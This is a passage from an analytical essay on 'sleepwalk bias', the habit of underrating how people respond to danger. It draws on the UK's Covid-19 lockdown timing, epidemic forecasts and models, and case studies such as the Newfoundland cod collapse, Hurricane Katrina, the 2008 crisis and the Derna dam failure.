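The officials underestimated what people would do to avoid a disaster, a mistake that closely resembles sleepwalk bias. It also helped cause some sleepwalking, because the government put off measures it expected the public to abandon. How much difference this made is uncertain. Pagel notes that SAGE recommended a lockdown no more than a week before it began. She thinks the idea of fatigue probably delayed serious discussion of a lockdown, but that nobody can know whether better advice on behaviour would have changed the date.

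### What a week's delay cost

By 23 March, SAGE estimated that infections were doubling every three to four days and that London's intensive care units would be full within ten days. Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. According to the modelling she relied on, an earlier start would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* adds that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

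At that rate of doubling, infections would grow about fourfold in a week, so one might expect a lockdown a week earlier to prevent three-quarters of the deaths rather than half. Part of the difference is probably that people were already seeing less of each other in the week before the lockdown, which slowed the growth in infections.

The estimate of 23,000 covers only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not claim an earlier lockdown would have lowered the UK's death toll for the whole pandemic, which was 227,000 by 2023. People who escaped infection in April might have caught the virus in December. UnHerd (2025), a magazine critical of lockdowns, complained that the inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths at all. That dispute is more about the legal order than the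 delay. The virus spreads through contact, so fewer contacts in mid-March would have meant fewer infections, whether people cut them by choice or by law.

In terms of the three-branch forecast earlier, Britain ended up in the middle branch, where people respond strongly but late.

### Two million deaths if nobody reacted

On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which became famous for projecting 2.2 million deaths in the United States and 510,000 in Great Britain. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others (the basic reproduction number, or R0) and that 0.9% of infected people would die. On these assumptions, about 81% of each population would catch the virus within months.

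The team stated that its figures applied in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". It also estimated that if governments isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept older people away from others, deaths would fall by about half, but hospitals would still be overwhelmed. Only much stronger measures across the whole population would prevent that, and governments might have to keep them in place, on and off, until a vaccine arrived.

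Ferguson and his colleagues were therefore giving conditional forecasts, and they said the condition behind the most alarming one, that nobody would respond to the virus, was unlikely to hold. Critics who later mocked its figure of 2.2 million American deaths as a failed prediction ignored that condition. Americans did respond, and more than 1.1 million of them still died over the next three years. Britain's death toll was a little under half of its no-response figure. These totals reflect later variants and vaccines, so they cannot confirm the model, but they show that the danger was real.

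A no-response forecast can still mislead if people use it to measure what governments achieved. In June 2020, another Imperial team estimated that the measures taken by 11 European countries had saved about three million lives. They compared the actual number of deaths with the number in a simulated epidemic where people kept mixing as before. Some of those people would surely have stayed at home without being told to, so they deserve part of the credit for the lives saved.

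### Forecasts that left out the reaction

Other people had made unconditional predictions. The mid-2020 LessWrong post *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks) collects several from the early weeks that turned out too gloomy.

On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned that people should not have high hopes if their governments copied only a few superficial parts of China's policy. The Chinese authorities had forcibly isolated the sick and in some cases sealed people inside their homes. Within two months, countries including New Zealand and Germany had brought infections down using only some of China's measures. Government modellers expected London to run out of intensive care beds, but it did not. Tara Kirk Sell, an American expert on pandemic preparedness, said in a podcast that she had doubted stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States.

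The most dramatic example is the weakest evidence of sleepwalk bias. On 1 March, Wei Dai, a well-known contributor to LessWrong, predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. For that to happen, the virus would have had to kill between 5% and 20% of about 3.9 billion infected people. Early data suggested that 10% to 20% of infected people would need a hospital bed, and Dai apparently expected most of them not to get one. An Imperial estimate later put the share needing hospital at 4.4%. If the virus had killed 1% of those infected, the same number of infections would have meant 39 million deaths, so most of Dai's error came from overestimating how deadly the virus was rather than from ignoring how people would respond.

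His guess about infections was not far off in the long run. Researchers estimate that more than 40% of the world's population had caught the virus by November 2021, before the much more contagious Omicron variant spread. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million more deaths than usual in 2020 and 2021. The pessimists were most clearly wrong about speed. People's reactions spread the infections over years instead of months, so fewer patients needed hospital beds at once, and many people were vaccinated before they first caught the virus.

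The post's writer was looking for forecasts that had been too pessimistic and found many of them in the LessWrong community, so we can't tell from the list how common such errors were. The writer also notes that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus did better, consistently expecting fewer than 10 million deaths. They were right by the official count of about 7 million, but not by the WHO's estimate of excess deaths.

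Some forecasts were too optimistic. In late February Metaculus gave the virus a 19% chance of spreading to billions of people, which it eventually did, though one such outcome doesn't prove the forecast was mistaken. A clearer case is a blog post that the LessWrong writer praises as prescient. It argued that every modern population would accept draconian measures rather than let its health care collapse, which described spring 2020 well. But it also argued that China was unlikely ever to let infections reach high numbers again. That held for nearly three years, until the Chinese government abandoned its controls in December 2022. By late January a leading Chinese epidemiologist estimated that 80% of the population had been infected. The post correctly predicted a strong reaction but overestimated how long it would last.

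### The MNM effect

The LessWrong post calls the strong reaction the *Morituri Nolumus Mori* (MNM) effect. The Latin means "we who are about to die don't want to" and comes from Terry Pratchett's comic novel *The Last Hero*. According to the post, governments and individuals react strongly in the short term once a danger is obvious, but they don't plan ahead for it or keep up the effort once the threat recedes. This would explain both the lost month and the lockdown.

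Schubert commented that the MNM effect was close to what he had called sleepwalk bias, and the writer replied that they seemed to have found the same thing independently. The MNM effect describes how people behave, while sleepwalk bias is the mistake of leaving such behaviour out of a forecast. Asked whether he had made any predictions in advance, Schubert quoted an economist friend who had said on 9 March, in a discussion about sleepwalk bias, that most rich countries would not see much mortality, "but only due to drastic measures". The friend was right about the measures, which few people expected at the time, but underestimated the deaths.

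The writer's main evidence for the effect is the list of failed pessimistic predictions. More speculatively, the post uses the effect to explain a puzzle about the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Infections grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. In the United States, which had no consistent national policy, R stayed close to 1 for months in 2020. This is puzzling because nothing about a virus would make R settle at that value.

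The writer explains this by saying that people acted like a thermostat. When cases rose, they got scared and stayed in, and when cases fell, they relaxed and went out. Five weeks after publishing the post, the writer added that R in the United States had visibly swung above and below 1, as one would expect if people were reacting to news a few weeks old. Elster's hog farmers overshoot for the same reason.

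Governments that planned ahead could do better. European lockdowns lowered R to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's much harsher one lowered it to 0.4. The writer concludes that planning adds to the automatic reaction, so a little foresight can determine whether an epidemic persists or dies down.

The post discusses several limits to this effect. People need time to react and fairly accurate news of how bad things are, and the danger must not be too great. Cutting R from 2.4 to 0.8 is a two-thirds reduction. If R0 had been 2, the same reduction would have lowered R to about 0.7 and ended the first wave faster. If it had been 8, R would still have been about 2.7 and infections would have kept growing quickly. People who stayed at home in March 2020 didn't base that decision on these numbers, so it was partly luck that their effort was enough.

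A commenter made a deeper objection, fearing that the MNM effect had worked only because staying at home protects the person who does it as well as other people. If so, people could not rely on the effect for dangers where acting in the public interest does little for the person acting. Burning less coal, for instance, does almost nothing to protect your own house from climate change. The objection would also explain why governments did so little in January and February, when few politicians felt personally at risk.

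In the study that Pagel cites, people who followed the rules said they did so to care for others and out of social responsibility. Those who broke them usually had practical reasons, such as needing the money or looking after a relative. These accounts are only partial evidence, because people like to give flattering reasons. But many young adults, whom the virus rarely harmed, also stayed at home, which is harder to explain by self-interest alone.

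### An epidemic among cautious people

Economists have built epidemic models in which people become more careful as infections rise and less careful as they fall. The standard model divides a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered and become immune. Let S be the share who can still catch it and I the share who are infected. Each infected person then passes the disease to R0 × S others on average, because some of the people they meet are immune. Infections peak when S has fallen far enough for R0 × S to equal 1. Nobody in this model becomes more careful, so people meet as many others at the height of the epidemic as they did before it.

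Fukuda, Kos and Wolf (2021), in *Epidemics with Behavior*, let people choose. Each healthy person decides what fraction *d* of their normal contacts to give up. Giving up contacts is unpleasant, and each further step is more unpleasant than the one before, so the total cost is (c/2)*d*², where c measures how much people dislike distancing. The benefit is a lower chance of infection, which is proportional to the share of people infected. A sensible person keeps cutting contacts until the next cut costs as much as it is worth, which gives a very simple rule:

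*d* = kI

The number k is larger when infection is more harmful or more likely at each meeting, and smaller when distancing is more unpleasant. People keep a fraction 1 − kI of their normal contacts, or none if kI is more than 1. If k is 50, people give up half their contacts when 1% of the population is infected, and all of them at 2%.

Infections now stop growing when R0 × S × (1 − kI) = 1. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so S is close to 1. With Report 9's R0 of 2.4 and k = 50, the equation becomes 2.4 × (1 − 50I) = 1, which gives I = 1.2%. The table compares this example with the standard model, assuming people are infectious for a week on average.

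| | Nobody reacts | People react, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share infected at one time | 22% | 1.2% |
| Time for 40% of people to catch the disease, once about 1% are infected | under 3 weeks | about 10 months |
| Share who catch it in the end | 88% | about 60% |

The peak is lower by a factor of almost 20 only because people protect themselves. Anyone who uses the left-hand column as a prediction assumes that nobody would change their plans when a fifth of their neighbours were ill.

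The right-hand column also describes a bad outcome. If 1.2% of the UK's 67 million people have a disease that kills 0.9% of those who catch it, about 1,000 people die every day. Britain's worst days in spring 2020, when the country was already under lockdown, were not much worse, with almost 1,500 deaths according to the BBC. An R of 1 means that the epidemic is steady, but the steady level can be terrible. People in the model accept this because, as in the commenter's objection, each of them weighs only their own risk and not the risk of infecting others.

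Fukuda and colleagues also proved that caution alone cannot end an epidemic early. Once infections fall, people go back to normal, and the disease keeps spreading until enough are immune. With an R0 of 2.4, at least 58% must catch it. Caution helps a great deal if a vaccine arrives during those ten months, and much less if one never does.

In the model, a more contagious disease can have a *lower* peak, because each meeting is riskier and people avoid more of them. With R0 at 8 and the same attitudes, k rises to 167 and infections stop growing at about 0.5%. This seems to contradict the LessWrong post, whose writer thought that an R0 of 8 would overwhelm the reaction. But people in the model know today's infection rate and can give up seven-eighths of their contacts whenever they choose, and real people have neither advantage. Nurses, bus drivers and people in crowded homes can't cut their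 contacts that much, and if cases double every day or two, people who learn about infections two weeks late will react far too late. The post's pessimism is therefore the safer assumption for a very fast disease.

By the same reasoning, a measure that makes each meeting safer could raise the peak, because people would meet more often. Fukuda and colleagues present this as a possibility, not a finding about masks, and cite evidence that mask mandates reduced cases and deaths in the United States. They also show that making meetings safer always reduces the total number of people who catch the disease.

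### Fear and the law

To judge whether people protect themselves, we need to know how much of the reaction in 2020 was voluntary. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied this with mobile phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses. They compared businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a county or state border, where only one side was under a stay-at-home order. People on both sides had the same local news and much the same risk of infection, so a difference in visits is probably due to the order.

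Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points overall. Legal orders explained only 7 of those points, and people's own choices explained the rest. Visits began to fall before the orders came, and fell further where more people had died nearby. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones, which no law required. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only slightly.

This is strong evidence that people react to danger without being forced to, but it doesn't show that governments hardly mattered. When a governor orders people to stay at home, residents across the border hear about it too and may take it as a sign of danger. The comparison counts only an order's extra effect on the people it covers, so it misses any fear the order spreads on both sides. The study also measures shop visits, which are only one source of infection, and does not measure deaths. Orders may matter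 more when people are tired of being careful. In autumn 2020 Northern Ireland let its restrictions lapse for a week between two periods of closure, and Hallett notes that cases rose by 25%, although other causes may have contributed.

Sweden relied more on advice, and less on legal orders, than most of Europe. It closed few businesses in the spring, but Swedes cut back their contacts anyway, and deaths stayed far below what the standard model implies. By the end of 2020, however, Sweden had about ten times as many deaths per head as Norway, which had locked down early. The gap narrowed later, and over the first three years Sweden's excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe by several estimates. Sweden's record is therefore good evidence against forecasts that assume nobody reacts, but it is much less clear evidence of what laws add.

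### What happened when the alarm faded

The MNM effect implies that people will relax as soon as the danger seems to have passed, even if it is about to return. This happened in Britain in August 2020, when few people were in hospital and the government subsidised restaurant meals through a scheme it had devised without scientific advice. Scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic, and by autumn the country had far better tests and data than in March.

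The four governments nevertheless made many of the same mistakes, which Hallett calls inexcusable. The government in England introduced weak local restrictions, rejected a short lockdown in late September or early October, and then imposed a longer one on 5 November. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed stronger measures, and it acted on 23 October. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures. Cases there grew more gradually, and it did not need a national lockdown that autumn. In December all four governments kept their plans to relax the rules for Christmas while the more contagious Alpha variant spread, and changed course only when infections had become critical. England entered a third lockdown in January.

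This second failure is harder to excuse than the first, because ministers had recently seen how fast the virus could spread and how willing the public was to stay at home. A forecaster who had learned from the spring only that governments act decisively when hospitals are about to fill would have correctly predicted the November lockdown. But a forecaster who had concluded that governments now took the virus seriously and would act in good time would have expected action too early, an error known as anti-sleepwalk bias.

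By the time the Delta variant emerged in spring 2021, the governments had learned something, and they postponed the planned easing of restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first. But they still had no detailed plan for a variant that could evade the vaccines, although their advisers had repeatedly called such a variant the biggest strategic risk. Omicron, which arrived that winter, was milder than earlier variants, and most adults had been vaccinated, but it spread so fast that more than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that if Omicron had been as severe as the variants before it, the consequences would have been disastrous.

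## Disasters that were foreseen and not prevented

Britain lost a month in February 2020, but other governments have had years or decades of warning and not acted in time. The business scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins described such cases in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). A predictable surprise is a disaster that catches leaders unprepared although they had "all of the evidence necessary to anticipate" it, as Harvard's Program on Negotiation puts it. Sleepwalking is the failure to act before such a disaster.

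According to American City & County's *Predicting the predictable surprise*, Bazerman and Watkins blame cognitive, organisational and political biases for the failure to prevent foreseen disasters. People discount distant dangers, offices don't share information, and groups that profit from the status quo resist change.

After almost any disaster, someone can find an old warning about it, so a warning is good evidence of sleepwalking only if it was fairly specific, reached people who could act, and came with a recommendation that would have helped.

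### Newfoundland's northern cod

In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, and its government expected the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador to recover from years of heavy foreign fishing. *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019), by the conservation group Oceans North, recounts that in the 1980s small-boat fishermen near the shore caught fewer cod each year although they were fishing harder. They blamed the big trawlers offshore. In 1986 their association sponsored the Keats report, which Memorial University lists in its chronology of the fishery. The biologists who wrote it thought the government's estimates of the stock were too high.

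The warnings that the cod stock was shrinking were right. Government scientists had relied partly on how many fish the trawlers caught per hour. Cod gather in dense shoals, and crews with good sonar could keep filling their nets from the last few, so the catch per hour stayed high while the stock shrank. In early 1989 the scientists recognised the error and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's, but the government set it at 235,000.

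The fisheries minister also asked a panel led by Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, for an independent review. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, concluded that boats had been taking more than a third of the stock each year, although the government's target was about a fifth. The panel wanted the catch cut immediately to about a quarter of the stock, and returned to the target as soon as possible. According to the Implementation Task Force on Northern Cod (1990), the government accepted 27 of the panel's 29 recommendations. It still set that year's quota at almost 200,000 tonnes.

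In July 1992 a new minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year closure of the fishery. About 30,000 people lost their work, and the government did not end the moratorium until 2024.

Oceans North says that short-term economic concerns outweighed the science. That is a fair account of the years after 1989, but before then the official science was too optimistic, and officials could dismiss the inshore fishermen because they had a stake in the answer. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), written for Canada's Parliament, describes how foreign fleets were also overfishing cod just outside Canada's 200-mile limit. Some scientists think unusually cold water killed many fish too.

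### Hurricane Katrina

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees. In 1999 emergency planners began asking the US government for money to prepare for a catastrophic hurricane there. The Federal Emergency Management Agency provided it in 2004, after nearly five years of delays. That July, federal, state and local officials worked through a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam, a slow-moving Category 3 that sent water over the levees. The planners estimated that it would kill more than 60,000 people. Officials were supposed to turn the exercise into detailed plans for rescuing, sheltering and moving survivors, but the plans were still incomplete drafts when Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005.

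The final warnings were also specific. According to *Hurricane Katrina*, the report of a Senate inquiry, federal analysts wrote that the levees were at risk of breaching, and FEMA warned in internal slides that the damage could be worse than in the Pam exercise. The storm flooded about four-fifths of the city. The National Hurricane Center now puts the death toll across the region at about 1,400.

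Congress's other inquiry, the House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative*, took its title from a comparison with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which an earlier commission had blamed on a failure of imagination. The New York Sun's *House Report Slams Katrina Disaster Preparation* quotes the House report's verdict that "Passivity did the most damage".

Residents responded to the danger better than officials did. Pam's planners had assumed that only about a third of people would leave before the storm, but at least 80% of greater New Orleans did. After a chaotic evacuation the year before, Louisiana had improved its plan for using both sides of the motorways as outbound lanes. The larger evacuation probably explains much of the gap between the 60,000 deaths forecast and the 1,400 that occurred. Many of those who stayed had no car, or were old or ill, and the city left hundreds of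 school buses parked where floodwater ruined them.

Some of the danger was also hidden. Engineers later found that several floodwalls had collapsed before the water reached the height they were supposed to withstand. Better rescue and evacuation plans would have saved lives, but the city would still have flooded.

### The 2008 financial crisis

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. In the 1990s banks sold most of these contracts privately, or "over the counter", so regulators could not easily see who owed what to whom. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small US regulator, published a paper inviting comments on whether the market's rules were adequate. *Lessons Learned?*, a case study of the episode, gives the total face value of the contracts as $29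 trillion, which is far more than the money at risk.

Born had not yet proposed any rules. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* repeats a report that Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official, had called to tell her that 13 bankers in his office expected the paper to cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. Within hours of the paper's publication, the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, publicly objected. POGO's *How Clinton team thwarted effort to regulate derivatives* describes documents that show how hard senior officials worked to stop her.

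That autumn the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had huge derivative positions, nearly failed, and the Federal Reserve persuaded a group of banks to rescue it. Born told Congress in testimony (CFTC, 1998) that this should be a "wakeup call" about the unknown risks of these contracts. Despite this warning, Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules for the market. Born left in 1999, and a law passed in 2000 exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from regulation.

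Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave a different warning to a conference of central bankers in August 2005. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* he argued that fund managers earned large rewards for high returns and suffered little for losses, so they had reason to take risks that rarely led to losses but could cause very large ones. If many managers took the same risks, banks might stop lending to one another. He suggested making managers invest part of their pay in the funds they ran. Summers, who was in the audience, called the premise misguided.

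Banks stopped lending to one another in 2007 and 2008, after American house prices fell. The insurer AIG had sold derivatives that promised to cover losses on mortgage investments, and it could not pay. The US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, estimated that about four million American families had lost their homes by early 2011 and that households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth.

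The commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable, though four of its ten members dissented. Born, who later served on it, blames decades of deregulation for leaving the financial system extremely fragile (Born 2013). But she had not foreseen a housing crash, and the derivatives that ruined AIG hardly existed in 1998. New rules might have exposed or limited AIG's position, but they would probably not have stopped lenders from giving mortgages to people who could not repay them. Rajan came closer to describing what happened, but he did not say when it would happen, and his remedy would have taken years to change how managers behaved.

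### The Derna dams

The Libyan city of Derna lies at the mouth of a valley that is dry for most of the year but sometimes floods violently. In the 1970s the government built two dams to protect the city. The smaller was about a kilometre above the city, and the much larger Abu Mansour Dam was 11 kilometres further up.

The World Bank and UNESCO's *Breaking Point* (2026), a technical assessment of the failure, describes the warnings. By 1985 the dams were sinking far more than their designers had expected, and water was seeping beneath them. Inspectors confirmed the sinking in 1994, but neither they nor the 1985 inspectors considered the dams unsafe. Between 2002 and 2004 the Swiss engineering firm Stucky concluded that the designers had underestimated the floods. It recommended raising the Abu Mansour dam by 6.5 metres and adding more spillways, which carry away excess water. In 2007 the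 government hired a company to maintain the dams and build a third. The company had finished just over a fifth of the work when the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began, and nobody finished the rest.

The Libyan engineer Ashoor repeated the warning in public less than a year before the disaster. In *Estimation of the surface runoff depth of Wadi Derna Basin* (2022), he used rainfall, soil and land cover to estimate that a 1945 storm, which dropped about 145 millimetres of rain, sent 53 million cubic metres of water down the valley. The two reservoirs were designed to hold about 25 million together. In the Arabic summary he calls for immediate maintenance of the dams because a huge flood would be catastrophic for the people of the valley and city. In the English abstract he says only that the dams need periodic maintenance.

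On the night of 10 September 2023, Storm Daniel dropped between 150 and 300 millimetres of rain on the valley. The World Bank and UNESCO estimate that the rain sent between 25 and 100 million cubic metres of water towards the dams. The lower dam probably gave way at about 11 pm and Abu Mansour at about 2:40 am, sending a wave of about 7,000 cubic metres a second into a city whose drainage channel could carry 1,000.

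There is no agreed death toll. The assessment reports more than 4,000 dead and more than 10,000 missing across Libya as of January 2024. Gulf Times' *Libya presses on rebuilding flood-ravaged Derna but the trauma lingers* (2026) gives almost 4,000 dead in Derna, while Werner and Mohamed, in *Dams at increasing danger of collapse due to climate change and conflict*, cite estimates of 6,000 to 20,000 casualties. In July 2024 a court sentenced 12 current and former officials to up to 27 years in prison, according to ABC News' *A Libyan court gives 12 officials prison sentences over last year's deadly flooding*. A criminal case over the collapse was still open in August 2026, when a court in Benghazi adjourned it to wait for an accounting report, Ahmed Gomaa (2026) reported in the Egyptian newspaper Youm7.

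The World Bank and UNESCO think it unlikely that Stucky's recommendations would have prevented the dams' collapse in a flood this large. *How extreme rainfall and failing dams unleashed the Derna flood disaster* concludes that even sound dams would have given minimal protection, though their failure made the flood much worse. PreventionWeb describes a third study, in which Armon, Shmilovitz and Dente dispute that the disaster was unavoidable and blame poor planning of the dams. The most useful response to the warnings would therefore have been to move people out of the valley floor, permanently or on the evening of the storm. The head of the World Meteorological Organization said at the time that a working system of forecasts and evacuation could have prevented most of the deaths.

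### War in 1914 and a mudflow in 1985

In July 1914, governments had five weeks to avoid a European war that most of their leaders could see was possible. Each government feared losing the opening battles if it waited while its rivals mobilised. Mobilising was a reasonable precaution for each country, but once several had done it, war became very hard to stop. On 26 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed a conference of four powers, and Germany refused. The historian Christopher Clark called the leaders of 1914 "sleepwalkers", but Fritz Fischer had argued decades earlier that German leaders knowingly risked a major war.

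Colombia's Nevado del Ruiz volcano had been restless for almost a year when it erupted on 13 November 1985. A hazard map published the month before had shown the town of Armero in the path of possible mudflows. The eruption began shortly after 9 pm and melted ice on the summit. The mud reached Armero about two and a half hours later and killed more than 20,000 people, many of whom could have walked to higher ground. In a 1990 study, the geologist Barry Voight concluded that the authorities had not wanted to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and so delayed until the last possible minute. An official who evacuates a town whenever the danger reaches 10% will appear to have been wrong nine times in ten. But if a mudflow would kill 20,000 people, each evacuation saves 2,000 lives on average.

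### What the failures had in common

The last column of the table applies the five conditions that make sleepwalking likelier, from Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*.

| Disaster | Who would have paid for acting | Did people dispute the warning? | Could one body decide? | Schubert's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | Fishing towns | Yes, until 1989 | Largely, the federal government | Hard to observe, immediate concerns, free-riding |
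| Katrina | Taxpayers | Hardly | No | Immediate concerns, technical difficulty |
| 2008 crisis | Banks and fund managers | Yes | No | Hard to observe, immediate concerns, conflict between regulators |
| Derna | The Libyan state | Little, but few people heard it | Not after the civil wars began | Conflict, immediate concerns, technical difficulty |
| World War I | Any country that waited | Partly | No | Conflict, speed |
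| Armero | Officials, if the alarm proved false | Yes | Partly | Unclear whether it would happen, speed |

Settling the scientific questions was not enough to prevent these disasters. Few officials doubted that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans, and Canada's government cut the cod quota too little even after its scientists had corrected their estimates. Having a single authority in charge was not enough either, since Canada's fisheries minister could have closed the fishery at any time. Divided authority did make matters worse in Louisiana, where the city, state and federal governments each had part of the job, and in Libya, which had rival governments for much of the decade before the flood.

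The closest thing to a common cause is that the people who had to act faced a definite sacrifice soon, while the disaster might come late or never. If a city has a 2% chance of a catastrophic flood each year, a mayor who serves four years has a 92% chance of leaving office before one happens, so spending heavily on flood defences will usually look like a waste. Over 30 years, however, the chance of at least one such flood is about 45%. Managers had less reason to risk doing nothing about Y2K, because it had a fixed date.

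These features make sleepwalking more likely but don't guarantee it. Governments protected the ozone layer even though scientists argued about it for years and dozens of countries had to agree. These six cases were chosen because people failed, so they can't show how often people fail.

People usually responded to the danger, but too little or too late, as in Britain in March 2020. Canada cut its quotas, planners held the Pam exercise, most of New Orleans left, and Libya paid for some of the work on its dams.

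### Had anyone expected people to act?

These disasters count against Schubert's claim only where forecasters showed anti-sleepwalk bias, wrongly expecting people to act, because he never denied that sleepwalking happens. Most of those who gave warnings did not predict how others would respond. Ashoor did not say whether Libya would maintain its dams, and Harris told the minister what to do without predicting whether he would do it. The early official forecasts for cod were badly wrong, but mainly about the number of fish.

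In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, told Congress that he had been mistaken to rely on banks' self-interest to make them protect their shareholders. He had opposed regulation partly because he expected banks to guard against danger, and they did not.

The historian Niall Ferguson found that government bond prices, which fall when investors fear a war, barely moved until the last days of July 1914. Investors had seen diplomats settle several Balkan crises in the previous few years and apparently thought they would do it again. Because these investors had money at stake, their optimism is more convincing than an example invented afterwards. It is still a single case, and they might also have thought that a war would be short and cheap.

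Planners and officials both underestimated and overestimated how people would respond to Hurricane Katrina. The planners of the earlier Hurricane Pam exercise expected far fewer people to leave New Orleans than did, so anyone who had used their figure of 60,000 deaths as a prediction would have shown sleepwalk bias. Federal officials waited for the state to tell them what it needed, while the state and the city expected federal help to arrive sooner than it did. Each level of government relied on the others to act, and people waited for days in the flooded city.

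## Whether disaster forecasts are too pessimistic on the whole

Planners underestimated how many people would flee New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, and investors in July 1914 put too much faith in diplomats. Sleepwalk bias is the claim that forecasters more often expect too little of people's response to danger than too much, and more examples of either error cannot settle whether that is true.

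### What a fair test would need

A fair test would begin with a sample of old forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Some could come from government risk lists, such as the national risk register Britain has published since 2008, which gives rough likelihoods for dozens of dangers. Because officials write down the likelihoods beforehand, the register includes disasters that never happened. Officials may be calmer than campaigners, though, so the sample should also include books, scientific papers and newspaper articles picked at random from each year.

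Someone would then sort the forecasts into predictions, warnings and conditional forecasts, ideally without knowing the outcomes, since a person who knows that a disaster never happened may be tempted to excuse a failed prediction as a warning. Researchers could compare the predictions directly with events. To judge the warnings, they would have to estimate what would have happened if nobody had responded, which is hard even for a case as well documented as Y2K.

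The sample would also have to be large. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 dangers a 30% chance of ending in disaster, when the true chance is 20%. They expect six disasters and about four happen, but even if the true chance were 30%, there would be four or fewer nearly a quarter of the time. With 200 dangers, they expect 60 disasters and about 40 happen, a gap that luck alone would almost never produce. The dangers must be separate, too, because a hundred forecasts about Y2K would mostly be right or wrong together and so count as little more than one.

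Sleepwalk bias in particular is easier to test for, because we can usually see whether people responded even if we never learn how great the danger was. Researchers could collect old forecasts of responses, such as whether a government would pass a law or how many residents would leave a town. The Hurricane Pam planners' assumption that a third of people would leave New Orleans is one such forecast, and anyone can check it without guessing what would have happened under other circumstances. Nobody seems to have collected either sort of sample for disasters.

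### Why lists of examples mislead

Most arguments about sleepwalk bias rely on cases that people happen to remember. But people forget averted disasters, because a bridge that engineers strengthened in time isn't news. They remember false alarms, because those are embarrassing or funny. The table uses invented numbers for 200 warnings to show how far this could distort the record.

| What happened | Warnings | Share that people remember | Warnings remembered |
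|---|---|---|---|
| People averted a real danger | 140 | 5% | 7 |
| False alarm | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| The disaster happened | 20 | 90% | 18 |

In this example, people averted 140 of the 160 real dangers, or seven in eight. Someone working from memory would count only 7 averted out of 25 and conclude that people usually sleepwalk. They would also think that 44% of warnings were false alarms, when only 20% were. Faulty memory can therefore make the public look more passive, and forecasters more alarmist, than they are.

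Forecasts of human extinction have an even worse problem, because nobody would survive to report that one came true. If a thousand planets like ours had each faced a 50% chance of extinction last century, about 500 would still have inhabitants, and historians on every one of them would find that all past forecasts of extinction had failed. If the risk had been 1%, historians on about 990 planets would find the same thing. Historians therefore can't use their record of failed forecasts to work out which risk their planet faced. Smaller disasters leave survivors to record them, so this problem does not affect forecasts of floods or financial crises.

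### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The closest thing to a systematic test covers only alleged false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which regulators were accused of acting against a minor or nonexistent danger. Most of the cases came from four works, largely by critics of regulation. For each case, they checked the conclusions of international expert bodies, then those of national ones, and then the scientific literature.

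A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken a compulsory measure, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the suspected danger did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. About a third of the dangers turned out to be real, and scientists were still unsure about another third. Most of the others did not count because no regulator had acted or because the critics had considered only one of several risks.

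One of the four was swine flu, a new strain of which infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in January 1976 and killed one of them. It resembled the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and until then no new strain had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. About 40 million were vaccinated, some people died as a result, and the epidemic never came. The programme was still a reasonable bet financially. The less costly of the two previous pandemics had cost $3.9 billion, so a vaccine that prevented most of that loss would have been worth buying even if the chance of a pandemic was only 4% or 5%. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials feared that they could not distribute it fast enough.

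The other three were a 1977 American warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a government decision to have farmers plant extra corn in 1971 against a blight that didn't return, and American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

Hansen and Tickner found four real false alarms among 88 alleged ones, or about 5%. Because they started from alleged false alarms rather than all warnings, this shows that most of the allegations were wrong or unproven, not that 5% of warnings are false. Their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings would need a similar count of ignored warnings, which they did not make.

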